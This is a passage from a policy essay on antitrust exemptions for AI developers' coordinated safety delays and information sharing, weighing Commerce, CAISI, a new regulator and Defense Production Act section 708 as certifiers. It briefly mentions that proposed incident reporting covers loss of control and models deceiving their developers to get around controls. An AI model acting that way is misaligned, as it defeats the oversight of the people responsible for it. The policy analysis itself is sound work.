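Commerce's job is to help American business, and it actively does so in AI. The International Trade Administration received 78 applications from groups of companies that want federal help to export complete packages of AI technology, from hardware to models. The secretary chooses the winners, which may get government advocacy, federal financing and faster review of their export licenses.

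Commerce might be biased against approving coordinated delays, even if the industry asked for them. Holding back the best American models for two months gives foreign competitors time to catch up and leaves the department with less to promote. Commerce would probably approve requests to share evidence of Chinese distillation much more readily than requests to slow down. Either decision might reflect an official's concern for exports rather than the danger he was supposed to assess.

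NIST offers some protection, because its main job is measurement and it does not promote exports. Scientists at CAISI, its AI testing center, could write their finding before anyone in the secretary's office had seen the application. But the center works under the secretary, who can overrule its director. Congress would have to require that the finding go into the record unedited and that the secretary explain any departure from it.

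### One secretary with two powers

If Commerce issued the certificates, its secretary could both take a developer's model off the market and decide whether the developer may cooperate with its rivals. A developer negotiating over export controls would find it hard to refuse if the secretary suggested that it join a delay. Commerce would then certify the delay as a voluntary agreement between companies, and the government wouldn't have had to justify an order. If Congress copied the exporters' certificate, customers could recover no more than their actual losses.

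The secretary could also threaten controls against a company that refused to join the delay. From a safety point of view, this is the best argument for combining the powers. Commerce might be the only certifier able to stop a careless fourth developer from taking the other three's customers while they wait. But a cartel also needs someone to restrain outside competitors. If Commerce misjudged the danger, it would be giving three large companies an antitrust exemption and then restraining their competitor for them. In that case, Ferguson's suspicion of companies that want both regulation and an exemption would be entirely fair.

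The Commerce Department would keep its export controls even if another agency handled certification, so the secretary could still threaten a developer while the Antitrust Division reviewed its application. But a separate certifier could refuse to approve an agreement made under that pressure, and the developer would have someone outside the department to tell.

Requiring the Attorney General's agreement, as the exporters' certificate does, would be some check, though more on mistakes about competition than on favoritism, since the Attorney General and the Commerce Secretary serve the same president. Congress could also give the final decision to CAISI's director instead of the secretary. The director would probably need Senate confirmation, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) that lesser officials can't make final decisions for the executive branch without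 a superior able to review them. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could still fire the director.

### What a statute for CAISI could fix

The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would establish CAISI in law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the draft sets out frameworks for transparency and assessment, along with security testing of frontier models. Congress does not appear to have passed it. Other bills would go further and create an AI regulator inside Commerce.

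A statute establishing the center would partly answer the objection about goodwill. A secretary could no longer abolish the center with a memo, and developers would know it would probably still exist for their next model. Its scientists might also find it easier to deliver bad news. But if the center still needed permission to test models, it could not test the fourth developer's models without that developer's consent. For certification, the right to test outsiders' models and enough money to do so matter more than permanence.

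Making CAISI permanent would not by itself affect the secretary's two powers. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, and perhaps to give itself the power to override the decision. Without such rules, outsiders have to sue even to learn what the present system is. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, has gone to court for information about the unpublished framework.

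When exporters apply for an antitrust certificate, Commerce has to announce the application in the Federal Register, explain any refusal in writing and defend its decision if someone challenges it in court. The same duties would apply fairly easily to AI agreements on joint testing or common standards. A notice about a coordinated delay is trickier, because attackers might learn from it which models have serious flaws before anyone has fixed them. Commerce could publish the companies' names and the length of the delay at once, and hold back the test results until the danger has passed.

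## The case for a new AI regulator

CAISI needs a developer's permission to test a model, which is its main weakness as a certifier. A regulator that licensed, inspected or audited AI developers would not need permission. It could judge a safety agreement knowing what every large developer's models can do, including those of companies that had refused to join. It could also turn a useful private agreement into a rule that binds every large developer. If it could order a delay as well, developers might not need an antitrust exemption. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals for such a regulator.

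### From a private agreement to a public rule

Suppose the three developers who want a 60-day hold applied to a regulator whose inspectors already worked in their offices. The inspectors would know how the models had done on hacking tests and what release date each company had planned before the danger came up. They could also check how the fourth developer's model compared.

A regulator would also receive reports of failures. Under the July version of one proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, reportable incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), a loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

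The bigger advantage is that a regulator could bind companies that never signed the agreement. Suppose the three developers agree not to sell a model until an outside team has spent two weeks trying to make it attack a hospital. A fourth company can skip the test and sell first. If the regulator made the test compulsory, the fourth company would have to run it too, and the other three could drop their agreement along with its antitrust risk. Small companies that couldn't afford the test could object during the rulemaking, a chance they don't get when three rivals sign a contract.

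Some advocates want public rules because they distrust private ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked Congress to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted a law requiring them at every company.

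### The three proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
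| Latest step | Summary released November 19, 2026 | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft released December 2 |
| Who evaluates | Private verification organizations | Private verification organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Control over models | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

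Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23, the same day as the stand-alone Schiff–Banks bill. Their bill gave the main job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules and license the private verification organizations. Those organizations would review a very large developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Such a review could show that a company is careful without showing whether its next model can break into a hospital network. The original bill also included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to Policy Gradients, a Foundation for American Innovation newsletter that strongly supported the bill. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revised version.

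Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing system, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would require government evaluators to test models before companies used them, even internally. CAISI could make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight, which would let it ban fully automated AI research. This is close to the speed limits that Amodei asked for in November. The draft is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

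The proposals differ on who picks the regulator's head. In July's FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary. In the June discussion draft that preceded it, the secretary appoints CAISI's director, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. A 2024 Senate bill for an AI Safety Review Office, also in Commerce, instead had the White House nominate an under secretary, MeriTalk reports. A secretary can normally fire an official he appoints, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could fire the head under either arrangement. Hashim and colleagues don't describe how MONITOR or the SAFE AI Act would fill the post. The method of appointment may not matter much under the SAFE AI Act, because the Commerce Secretary holds the power to block a release.

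These proposals probably leave antitrust law as it is. An antitrust exemption would be notable enough to mention, but Hashim and colleagues mention none, nor does *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Schiff is the lead sponsor of both MONITOR and the Schiff–Banks bill, which suggests that he sees a regulator and an exemption as serving different purposes.

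### Whether an order makes the exemption unnecessary

If a regulator orders all four developers to wait 60 days, obeying is not a conspiracy, and no judge has to determine their motives. The order also binds the careless fourth developer, which a contract among the other three could not do. The regulator would have to give reasons that could withstand review in court, so the public would get more of an explanation than it would from the Schiff–Banks bill's secret notices.

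Developers could ask for the order together. Under the Supreme Court's *Noerr–Pennington* doctrine, competitors don't break antitrust law by jointly petitioning the government, even for a rule that hurts their rivals, unless the petition is a sham. The three developers could take their test results to the regulator and request a delay for everyone. They would still risk antitrust liability if they agreed to hold their models back while waiting for an answer.

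How well this works depends on the powers Congress grants. The SAFE AI Act fits the argument best because CAISI could limit the pace of development as well as releases. MONITOR's approvals apply only to releases, so they would not replace an agreement to stop training larger models. Congress could also pass a much weaker law. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a leaked draft Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. A law like that would leave developers with as much reason to want an exemption as they have now.

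Disagreement between the regulator and the developers is the harder case. If the regulator approved all three models and the developers still wanted to wait, a plaintiff would cite the approvals as proof that the danger was exaggerated. An administration eager to stay ahead of China might approve models that worried its own testers, and without an exemption the developers would have no lawful way to hold back together. People who trust the regulator may accept that result because they think companies shouldn't overrule it as a group.

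Orders are also a poor substitute for sharing information, because sending an urgent warning through a regulator would slow it down. So a strong regulator would remove most of the need to exempt coordinated delays, but little of the need to exempt information sharing. Congress could reasonably pass the information-sharing half of the Schiff–Banks bill and leave delays to the regulator.

### When regulation displaces antitrust law

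A regulatory statute can sometimes protect companies from antitrust suits even if it doesn't mention antitrust. Under the doctrine of implied immunity, a court infers that Congress meant the statute to prevail where it conflicts with antitrust law. The leading modern case is *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007). Investors sued ten investment banks that had jointly sold shares in newly listed technology companies. They alleged that the banks had agreed to sell only to customers who promised to buy more shares later at rising prices, pay unusually high commissions or also buy less attractive shares. The Supreme Court ruled for the banks.

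Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion asked whether the suit was "clearly incompatible" with securities law, and considered four things:

- whether the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had authority over the conduct
- whether it had used that authority
- whether the two bodies of law might give companies conflicting instructions
- whether the conduct was central to what securities law regulates

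The banks won even though the Court assumed that securities law forbade what they had allegedly done. Banks selling new shares may lawfully ask investors how many they want and at what price, and those talks are hard to distinguish from the forbidden ones. Breyer feared that juries around the country would disagree about which talks were lawful and so deter banks from lawful cooperation.

AI developers could make much the same argument about test results and launch plans, which are hard to discuss separately. But a new regulator would have no record of supervising such discussions, so the argument would be weakest in the regulator's first years. Companies also wouldn't know whether they were immune until a court ruled. Congress can also rule out implied immunity. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court found none for telephone companies because the Telecommunications Act of 1996 expressly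 preserved antitrust law. A similar sentence in an AI bill would probably defeat the developers' argument.

Even without such a sentence, a regulator's permission gives much less protection from antitrust law than its order does. In 1963, in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank*, the Supreme Court held a bank merger illegal although the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, had approved it. The approval allowed the banks to merge but did not require them to, so they could obey both laws by staying apart. MONITOR's approvals would work the same way. A developer with approval may release its model or withhold it, and breaks no rule if it makes that choice alone. If it agrees with its rivals to withhold the model, the approval is no defense. But if the regulator orders it to wait, antitrust law can't sensibly require it to release a model that another law forbids it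 to release.

A regulator could also approve the agreement itself. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that stockbrokers' fixed commissions, which looked like price fixing, were immune from antitrust law because the SEC could review and change the rates. Congress could give an AI regulator the same power over safety agreements. The regulator would then be a certifier, so Congress might as well write the exemption into the statute rather than make developers rely on a court to infer it.

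### How long it would take to build

Congress is slow. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends on January 3, 2027. Schiff introduced MONITOR with a month left, so he will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. The sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill will almost certainly have to do the same with theirs.

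Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it early in 2027, CAISI would get most of its new powers in the second half of 2028. The July FRONTIER Act set a faster schedule, with three sets of rules due within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the office responsible for those rules appears in a single line of the definitions. An agency probably could not hire its staff and write workable rules for auditors in six months. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau inherited staff and powers from existing agencies, but it still opened a year after Congress created it in 2010 and had no Senate-confirmed director for another two years.

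A new regulator could also be established long before it was able to do its job. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a plan for CAISI to check models before release, and warns that the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. The plan also relied on private assessors, an industry that would have to be built from scratch. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private organizations too.

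But this regulator would have few companies to watch. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five leading developers and suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than private ones. Congress would also be expanding CAISI instead of starting from nothing. Some private auditors may also be working before any law passes, because a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until December 31 to hire them, according to Hashim and colleagues. For these reasons, 18 months looks like a cautious estimate for testing five companies, though it may still be optimistic for writing standards that hold up in court.

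### Whether Congress can make it independent

After *Slaughter*, the president could fire the head of an AI regulator as easily as the head of any other certifying agency. The loss of protection from removal matters more for an AI regulator, because a president would be more tempted to control an agency with power over every major AI model.

Congress could still fix the problem of which department houses the regulator. All three proposals would put it under the Secretary of Commerce, whose department promotes American AI abroad and already controls its export. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes an alternative, Senator Bernie Sanders's September bill to create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its secretary would answer to the same president but would have no exports to promote. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence,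 which will put off many people who might otherwise support a separate department. Congress could move the regulator out of Commerce without adopting the ban, though a new department would presumably take even longer to build.

Evaluators' independence from developers also matters, and the proposals differ on it. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work for the government, while FRONTIER and MONITOR leave evaluation to outside organizations. If developers choose and pay those organizations, auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient. Government evaluators who spend years inside one company may also become lenient, as has happened with older regulators of single industries.

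### An interim certifier

Congress could pass an exemption now and name an interim certifier until the regulator was ready. The Antitrust Division could fill that role, with CAISI advising on the danger. Certificates might last only 60 or 90 days, so that the new regulator would not inherit approvals it would not have granted.

The SAFE AI Act has its own stopgap. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt models almost as soon as the bill passed. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office says these orders are for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Three developers whose models could help beginners attack hospitals next week might get such an order. Developers who found that AI was speeding up their own research beyond what they could check probably would not, since the danger is less immediate. An interim certifier would be most useful in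 the second case, but it would have to make a difficult judgment with little guidance.

Interim arrangements also tend to last. Developers who could get certificates from the Antitrust Division would have less reason to lobby for a regulator that could inspect them, and Congress would feel less pressure to fund one. A fixed end date would help, but companies could lose their protection if the regulator opened late. To limit that risk, Congress could allow a single extension and let certificates already issued run their full term. By the time the regulator opened, the interim certifier would have a file of agreements, the test results behind them, and some evidence of whether the companies had kept to the terms. The regulator could then turn the agreements that had worked into rules for all developers.

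## The case for a national security body

Congress could take years to create an AI regulator, but the president can already give competitors an antitrust defense for security work. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets a federal agency sponsor an agreement among companies to help with national defense. The sponsor could be the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, or any other agency with a Senate-confirmed official to run the process. No administration appears to have used section 708 for AI, but the Energy Department has recently used it for about 90 nuclear companies.

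### What security agencies know

Security agencies already track most of the dangers the Schiff–Banks bill covers, including foreign spies, terrorists looking for weapons, and attacks on power grids and hospitals. If three developers say their next models would help a beginner break into a hospital network, CAISI can measure how much the models help. An intelligence agency may know whether anyone is planning such an attack. It may also know that a foreign government's hackers already have the same ability, in which case a 60-day hold would mainly protect against criminals.

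Much of this evidence is classified. A civilian certifier might get it late or in a vague summary, and could not easily check it. Developers may need some of it too. If a U.S. intelligence agency learned that a foreign government had stolen one company's model weights, the other companies would want the technical details that day. That agency is best placed to decide what it can share without exposing a source.

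Security agencies also expect to act on incomplete evidence and at short notice, while antitrust lawyers usually have months. The White House evidently values the security agencies' judgment, since its June executive order left the main technical decision about powerful models to the NSA's director.

The case for a security agency is weaker for the other dangers the bill covers. Foreign intelligence adds little to judging whether a developer can still check the work of an AI that improves itself, because that depends on the developer's own systems. Security agencies also have no particular skill at spotting cartels. Section 708 addresses this by involving the antitrust agencies in almost every step.

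### From the opening finding to approval

The procedure, set out in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense), begins when the president finds that there may be a "direct threat" to national defense or its preparedness programs. The president can then invite companies to negotiate or delegate the job to a Senate-confirmed official, who becomes the sponsor. The sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching any company, and needs the Attorney General's approval to go ahead. The Attorney General has delegated all these duties to the head of the Antitrust Division.

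The sponsor also needs procedural rules, which it writes after public comment and with the Attorney General's approval. It then chairs the meetings at which the companies draft their agreement. The Attorney General and the FTC's chair, or their delegates, attend. The sponsor announces each meeting in the Federal Register a week ahead, and anyone interested can come unless the discussion would reveal classified or commercially confidential information. Open and closed meetings both require a verbatim transcript.

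Two officials must approve the agreement. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary for national defense and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, must find that the agreement's purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" through a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement. The agreement takes effect only after the Attorney General publishes that finding.

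The Antitrust Division could stop a 60-day hold by withholding the second approval. It might decide that developers could release their models to hospital security teams first, or that the sponsor could ask each developer separately to wait. But if no milder plan would work, the Division cannot refuse on the ground that customers would lose too much. The sponsor has already decided that the agreement is necessary, and the statute doesn't require anyone to weigh the danger against the lost competition.

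A federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry out the agreement. The companies must open their records to the sponsor and both antitrust agencies. They must also be "reasonably representative" of their industry, so the three developers might have to invite smaller rivals. The agreement expires after five years unless both officials renew it. Either official can change or end it at any time, and the companies lose protection for anything they do afterwards. Five years is much too long for most coordinated delays, so developers would want an earlier end date in the text.

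### The limits of the defense

A section 708 agreement gives companies a defense to civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The companies must prove that they followed the rules, that their conduct fell within the agreement, and that the government "authorized and actively supervised" it. The defense fails if the plaintiff shows that the companies acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

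The defense covers only agreements that the president or his delegate initiates. Competitors who work out a delay among themselves and then look for a sponsor have no protection for their earlier talks, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had held by mid-September.

Plaintiffs' lawyers often add claims under state consumer protection law or for unjust enrichment, which also gives them a way around the defense. In *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements*, Toto, Sigillito and Gidley (2020) concede that the statute arguably doesn't cover those claims, but they think courts should read it more broadly because the defense would otherwise fail in the emergencies it exists for.

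Developers could also face claims from business customers whose contracts promise access to a new model by a certain date. Section 708 gives a company a defense to these claims too if it broke the contract mainly because of what it did under an approved agreement during an emergency, though it must still limit the customer's losses.

### Why Congress narrowed the 1950 immunity

The original section 708 was far more generous, giving companies complete immunity for anything they did at the president's request under a voluntary agreement. Within a year the government had approved 30 agreements, including some among makers of tanks, artillery shells and military trucks (Toto et al.).

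Congress began to narrow the exemption in 1955. By the time it relaxed the rules in 1969, the exemption covered only agreements on military equipment that the Defense Department bought. In 1975 Congress replaced the immunity with a defense that companies had to prove in court. The Senate report on the change said the law should grant antitrust immunity only in narrow language and had to balance national defense against competition. The 1975 version also required a finding of a direct threat and a "good faith" test, according to a bill summary at the Ford Library.

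The good faith test for defense contractors lasted until 1991. A House report called it vague and unreasonably difficult to meet, and Congress replaced it with the present rule, under which the plaintiff has to show a bad purpose. The Schiff–Banks bill would require AI developers to prove good faith and also an exclusive purpose, which is harder to prove. The heavier burden makes some sense, though, because the bill lacks the supervision that section 708 provides. Under section 708, officials have approved the agreement and sat in on the meetings, so a court has less need to examine the companies' motives.

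### The nuclear fuel consortium

The Energy Department's recent agreement shows how long the process takes. On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the department to seek voluntary agreements with American nuclear companies because the country relies on foreign enriched uranium.

| Date | Step | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| August 25, 2025 | Energy Department publishes its procedural rules | 94 |
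| October 23, 2025 | First consortium meeting | 153 |
| November 17, 2025 | Draft agreement published, with a week for comments | 178 |
| December 12, 2025 | Antitrust Division approves the agreement | 203 |
| December 19, 2025 | Approval published, so the agreement can take effect | 210 |
| April 17, 2026 | Division approves a revised agreement and three plans of action | 329 |
| April 23, 2026 | Those approvals published | 335 |

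The dates come from the Department of Energy, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025) in the Code of Federal Regulations, and two Department of Justice notices, both titled *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025 and 2026).

The consortium had 90 member companies by April, according to Nuclear News' *DOE consortium begins new initiative aimed at growing fuel cycle* (2026). Any American company in the nuclear fuel cycle, including fuel users, can join for free if the department approves. Advisor Perspectives' *The Consortium Fueling the Nuclear Renaissance* lists the uranium producer Cameco, the enrichment company Centrus, the reactor developer Oklo and the power company Constellation among the signatories, and reports that the Federal Register published the approved agreement on July 6. One committee deals with fuel supplies, another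 with fuel use, and a third with workers, supply chains and finance.

Even if developers could skip the first five months, this pace would be too slow for a 60-day hold. The first approval became public 57 days after the consortium's first meeting. It covered only the general framework, and the plans of action, which describe what the companies will do, took another four months.

The comparison slightly overstates how slow section 708 is. Uranium policy was not urgent, and an agreement among four or five AI developers would be simpler than one among 90 nuclear companies. The Antitrust Division took just 25 days from the published draft to its decision. But the process was still slow during the pandemic, when the need was urgent. President Trump delegated his section 708 power to two health and security departments in March 2020, and the resulting agreement on medical supplies took effect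 in August.

Section 708 has an emergency route that lets a sponsor skip consulting the antitrust agencies in advance. It is available only if the president personally decides that an agreement is necessary after an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". Developers trying to prevent an attack on hospitals couldn't use this route until the attack had happened.

A standing agreement would suit AI better. The Defense or Homeland Security Department could negotiate it before a crisis, with a plan of action specifying which test results trigger a delay and how long it can last. If three models then failed the tests, their developers could stop at once, with a federal employee on the call. The Antitrust Division would have to approve the plan before anyone had measured the dangers it covers, and it might reasonably resist. For sharing warnings about stolen model weights or foreign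 distillation, the only obvious drawback of a standing agreement is the paperwork.

### Whether a delay fits a law about production

Most agreements under section 708 have aimed to produce or transport more goods. The FTC describes them as solving "production and distribution problems", and gives the example of shipowners who agree to lend vessels to the military in an emergency. A coordinated delay would instead reduce the supply of a product that the military wants.

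The statute's text is broader than this history suggests. Until 2009, an agreement had to help defend the country through preparedness programs and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply". Congress then removed those words from the operative clause, so an agreement now only has to "help provide for the national defense". The older language remains in the section's title and in the Energy Department's 2025 rules, so a plaintiff could still quote it.

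The act defines "national defense" to include homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. A 60-day hold to let hospitals repair their networks fits that definition fairly well, but a limit on how fast AI improves itself fits much less well, unless the developers could connect it to a specific threat.

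In 1951 the government also used section 708 to let banks, insurers and other lenders agree to withhold loans that might feed wartime inflation. Competing lenders jointly supplied less of their product because officials thought more of it would be harmful. Congress barred new credit agreements of this kind after June 1952 and removed the bar in 1969. The precedent is old and dates from the years of complete immunity, but it makes it hard to argue that section 708 has only been used to increase production.

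The developers would carry the risk that a judge disagreed. Their defense depends on an agreement that complies with section 708, so if a court found that such an agreement couldn't cover a delay, they could face treble damages for something two government departments had approved. The act's separate protection for companies that obey an official order later found invalid wouldn't help, because the act gives no protection from antitrust law except the section 708 defense.

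Section 708 is at least permanent. Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists section 708 among the exceptions. The definition of national defense is not on that list, so a lapse could leave section 708 in force with its most important term undefined. A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill to renew the act for five years. The bill would also create a subcommittee of officials to study how AI and other new technologies affect national defense, but the Congressional Research Service doesn't describe any change to the antitrust defense. Congress could settle whether section 708 covers agreements to delay dangerous AI models by adding a sentence that explicitly allows them.

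### Who would know about a secret certificate

A section 708 agreement can't be entirely secret. The Attorney General must publish the finding in the Federal Register, and the statute makes no exception for classified subjects. The sponsor must also announce closed meetings within ten days of holding them. The public can read the agreement and the transcripts, except for material that is classified, confidential under another law, or a trade secret.

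In practice the public learns little. Both notices about the nuclear consortium repeat the legal test and describe the consortium's work, but neither explains why a less anticompetitive arrangement wouldn't do. The Energy Department also closed more than two dozen meetings to the public in March 2026 to protect commercial information, not military secrets. Its *Notice of Closed Meetings to Implement Voluntary Agreements and Related Plans* (2026) disclosed them on April 9, when only the March 31 meetings fell within the previous ten days. Unless the department had given earlier notice, it missed the ten-day deadline for all the others. If officials are this slow to disclose meetings about uranium, they are unlikely to be quicker with meetings about AI models that can attack hospitals.

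A rival or a customer could sue in the federal court in Washington for withheld records. The judge would decide afresh, could read the records in private, and would require the government to justify keeping them secret. This is a stronger right than anyone would have under the Schiff–Banks bill, which keeps notices confidential. But the judge would rule only on whether to release the documents, and a short delay would probably end before the ruling.

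To challenge the agreement itself, a customer would have to bring an antitrust case. The developers would then need to prove that their conduct fell within the agreement, and some of the proof might be classified. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep such evidence out of court. As a result, the customer might lose a good case, or the developers might lose a good defense because they couldn't show the judge what the government had told them, and it is hard to predict which.

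It would be a mistake for Congress to pass a new statute letting a security agency issue completely secret certificates for coordinated delays. Customers would notice that no new models had arrived, but would assume that development was running late. If three of four developers agreed to a delay, the fourth might not learn that its rivals had a private arrangement with the government, or what they had told the government about its models. Neither the customers nor the fourth developer could sue over an agreement they did not know about.

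### Who could check it instead

If the evidence has to stay secret, people with security clearances can provide some of the scrutiny that normally comes from the public. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already appoints cleared outside lawyers to raise arguments the government is unlikely to make. A certifier could likewise appoint a lawyer and an economist to represent customers and any developer left out of the agreement. They would need access to everything the certifier saw and a right to appeal its decision. The drawback is that people with the right clearances have often worked for the security agencies or their contractors, and some will hope to do so again.

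Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, could check afterwards whether officials had ignored test results or favored a company. They are less suited to judging whether a delay did more good than harm. The president can also remove them. Trump fired more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

Congress already receives a copy of every section 708 agreement, along with yearly reports from the sponsors and the Attorney General. But the committees responsible for the Defense Production Act are House Financial Services and Senate Banking. The intelligence committees have far more experience handling secrets, and the judiciary committees know antitrust law. An AI statute should probably send the full record to all of them. Members from both parties would see the evidence, though they couldn't reveal it. They could question the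 certifier in a closed hearing, and a senator who said publicly that she was unconvinced would be hard to ignore.

None of these reviewers can demand compensation, as a customer with a lawyer can, so the secrecy should be temporary. A flaw in hospital software needs to stay secret only until the hospitals have fixed it. Congress could require the certifier to publish the record 90 days after a delay ends, unless a judge agrees to a longer period, and could start the time limit for lawsuits only once the record is published. Some evidence, such as the identity of a spy, would have to stay secret for decades, but the length of the delay and its effect on customers rarely would.

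### A certifier that is also a customer

The Defense Department buys AI from the companies whose agreements it would judge. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. As a large customer, it has a good reason to oppose cartels that would raise its prices. That is less of a safeguard when the agreement is to delay a release, since developers could hold a model back from the public while letting the military use it. The department might then approve a 60-day delay partly because it would have the model to itself during that time. If the developers wanted to hold the model back from the military too, the department would have an equally strong reason to reject the delay.

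The department's early 2026 dispute with Anthropic is a warning about how the department treats a supplier that refuses its terms. The department wanted AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree, threatening to compel it under the Defense Production Act or label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth announced the designation, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night.

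Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the company was likely to prove they were illegal retaliation for its public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

The department had a serious argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses what it buys. The dispute was also about contract terms, not an antitrust certificate. Still, it is fairly strong evidence against making this department the certifier. The secretary made an official finding about a company's security risk during a negotiation with that company, and one of its main competitors benefited the same day. Deciding whether Anthropic's next model was too dangerous to release would be a similar finding, and most of the evidence might be secret.

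Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is a particular problem for section 708 because another part of the same act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and prioritize them. A developer might find it as hard to decline a voluntary agreement proposed by the Defense Secretary as one proposed by a Commerce Secretary who administers export controls. It might also hesitate to propose a delay that the Defense Department would dislike.

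The president could avoid much of this conflict of interest by choosing a sponsor that buys less AI. Homeland Security is the natural choice for agreements on cyberattacks. For nuclear dangers, it is the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has recent experience with section 708. Congress could also bar any department from sponsoring an agreement among its own large suppliers. The conflict is harder to avoid with the NSA, which probably knows more about hacking than any other agency but belongs to the Defense Department. It would be assessing a model whose price its parent department may be negotiating. Homeland Security could use the NSA's assessment as evidence and have CAISI repeat the tests.

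## Who can judge the danger and the loss of competition

Homeland Security would borrow hackers from the NSA, the antitrust agencies would borrow testers from CAISI, and CAISI would borrow economists from the antitrust agencies. No candidate could certify a 60-day hold from its own knowledge, because a certifier has to answer four questions that depend on different evidence:

- Is the danger real?
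- Would the agreement reduce it?
- Is there a less restrictive way to reduce it?
- What does competition lose?

Testers can usually tell whether a danger is real. They could give beginners the new model and a copy of a hospital network, give a similar group only the models already on sale, and compare the number of break-ins. Other dangers are harder to measure. In early December Amodei proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The pause would start at a fixed stage of development, whether or not the model had failed a test, so a certifier might have to judge a danger that nobody had yet observed.

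To judge whether the agreement would reduce the danger, the certifier has to forecast what hospitals will fix in 60 days, what the fourth developer will release, and whether the three developers would have waited without it. Developers sometimes wait. For example, AIAIAI.FYI reports that Anthropic has delayed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for its next model by six weeks.

Finding a less restrictive alternative takes both technical and economic knowledge. The obvious one is to let the companies that defend networks use the models first, but that can also hurt competition. In Project Glasswing, about 40 large companies share technical data and have early access to a powerful model. ProMarket, a competition policy publication at the University of Chicago, warns that these companies can secure their systems before smaller rivals can, and that courts might treat the arrangement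 as an illegal boycott.

How much competition is lost depends on companies' launch plans and on who is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive wants the slowdown, is currently winning the race. Share sales also matter, because a company about to sell shares would benefit from 60 days in which no rival could overtake it. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to go public, though OpenAI has put off its offering.

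### Why courts can't weigh safety against competition

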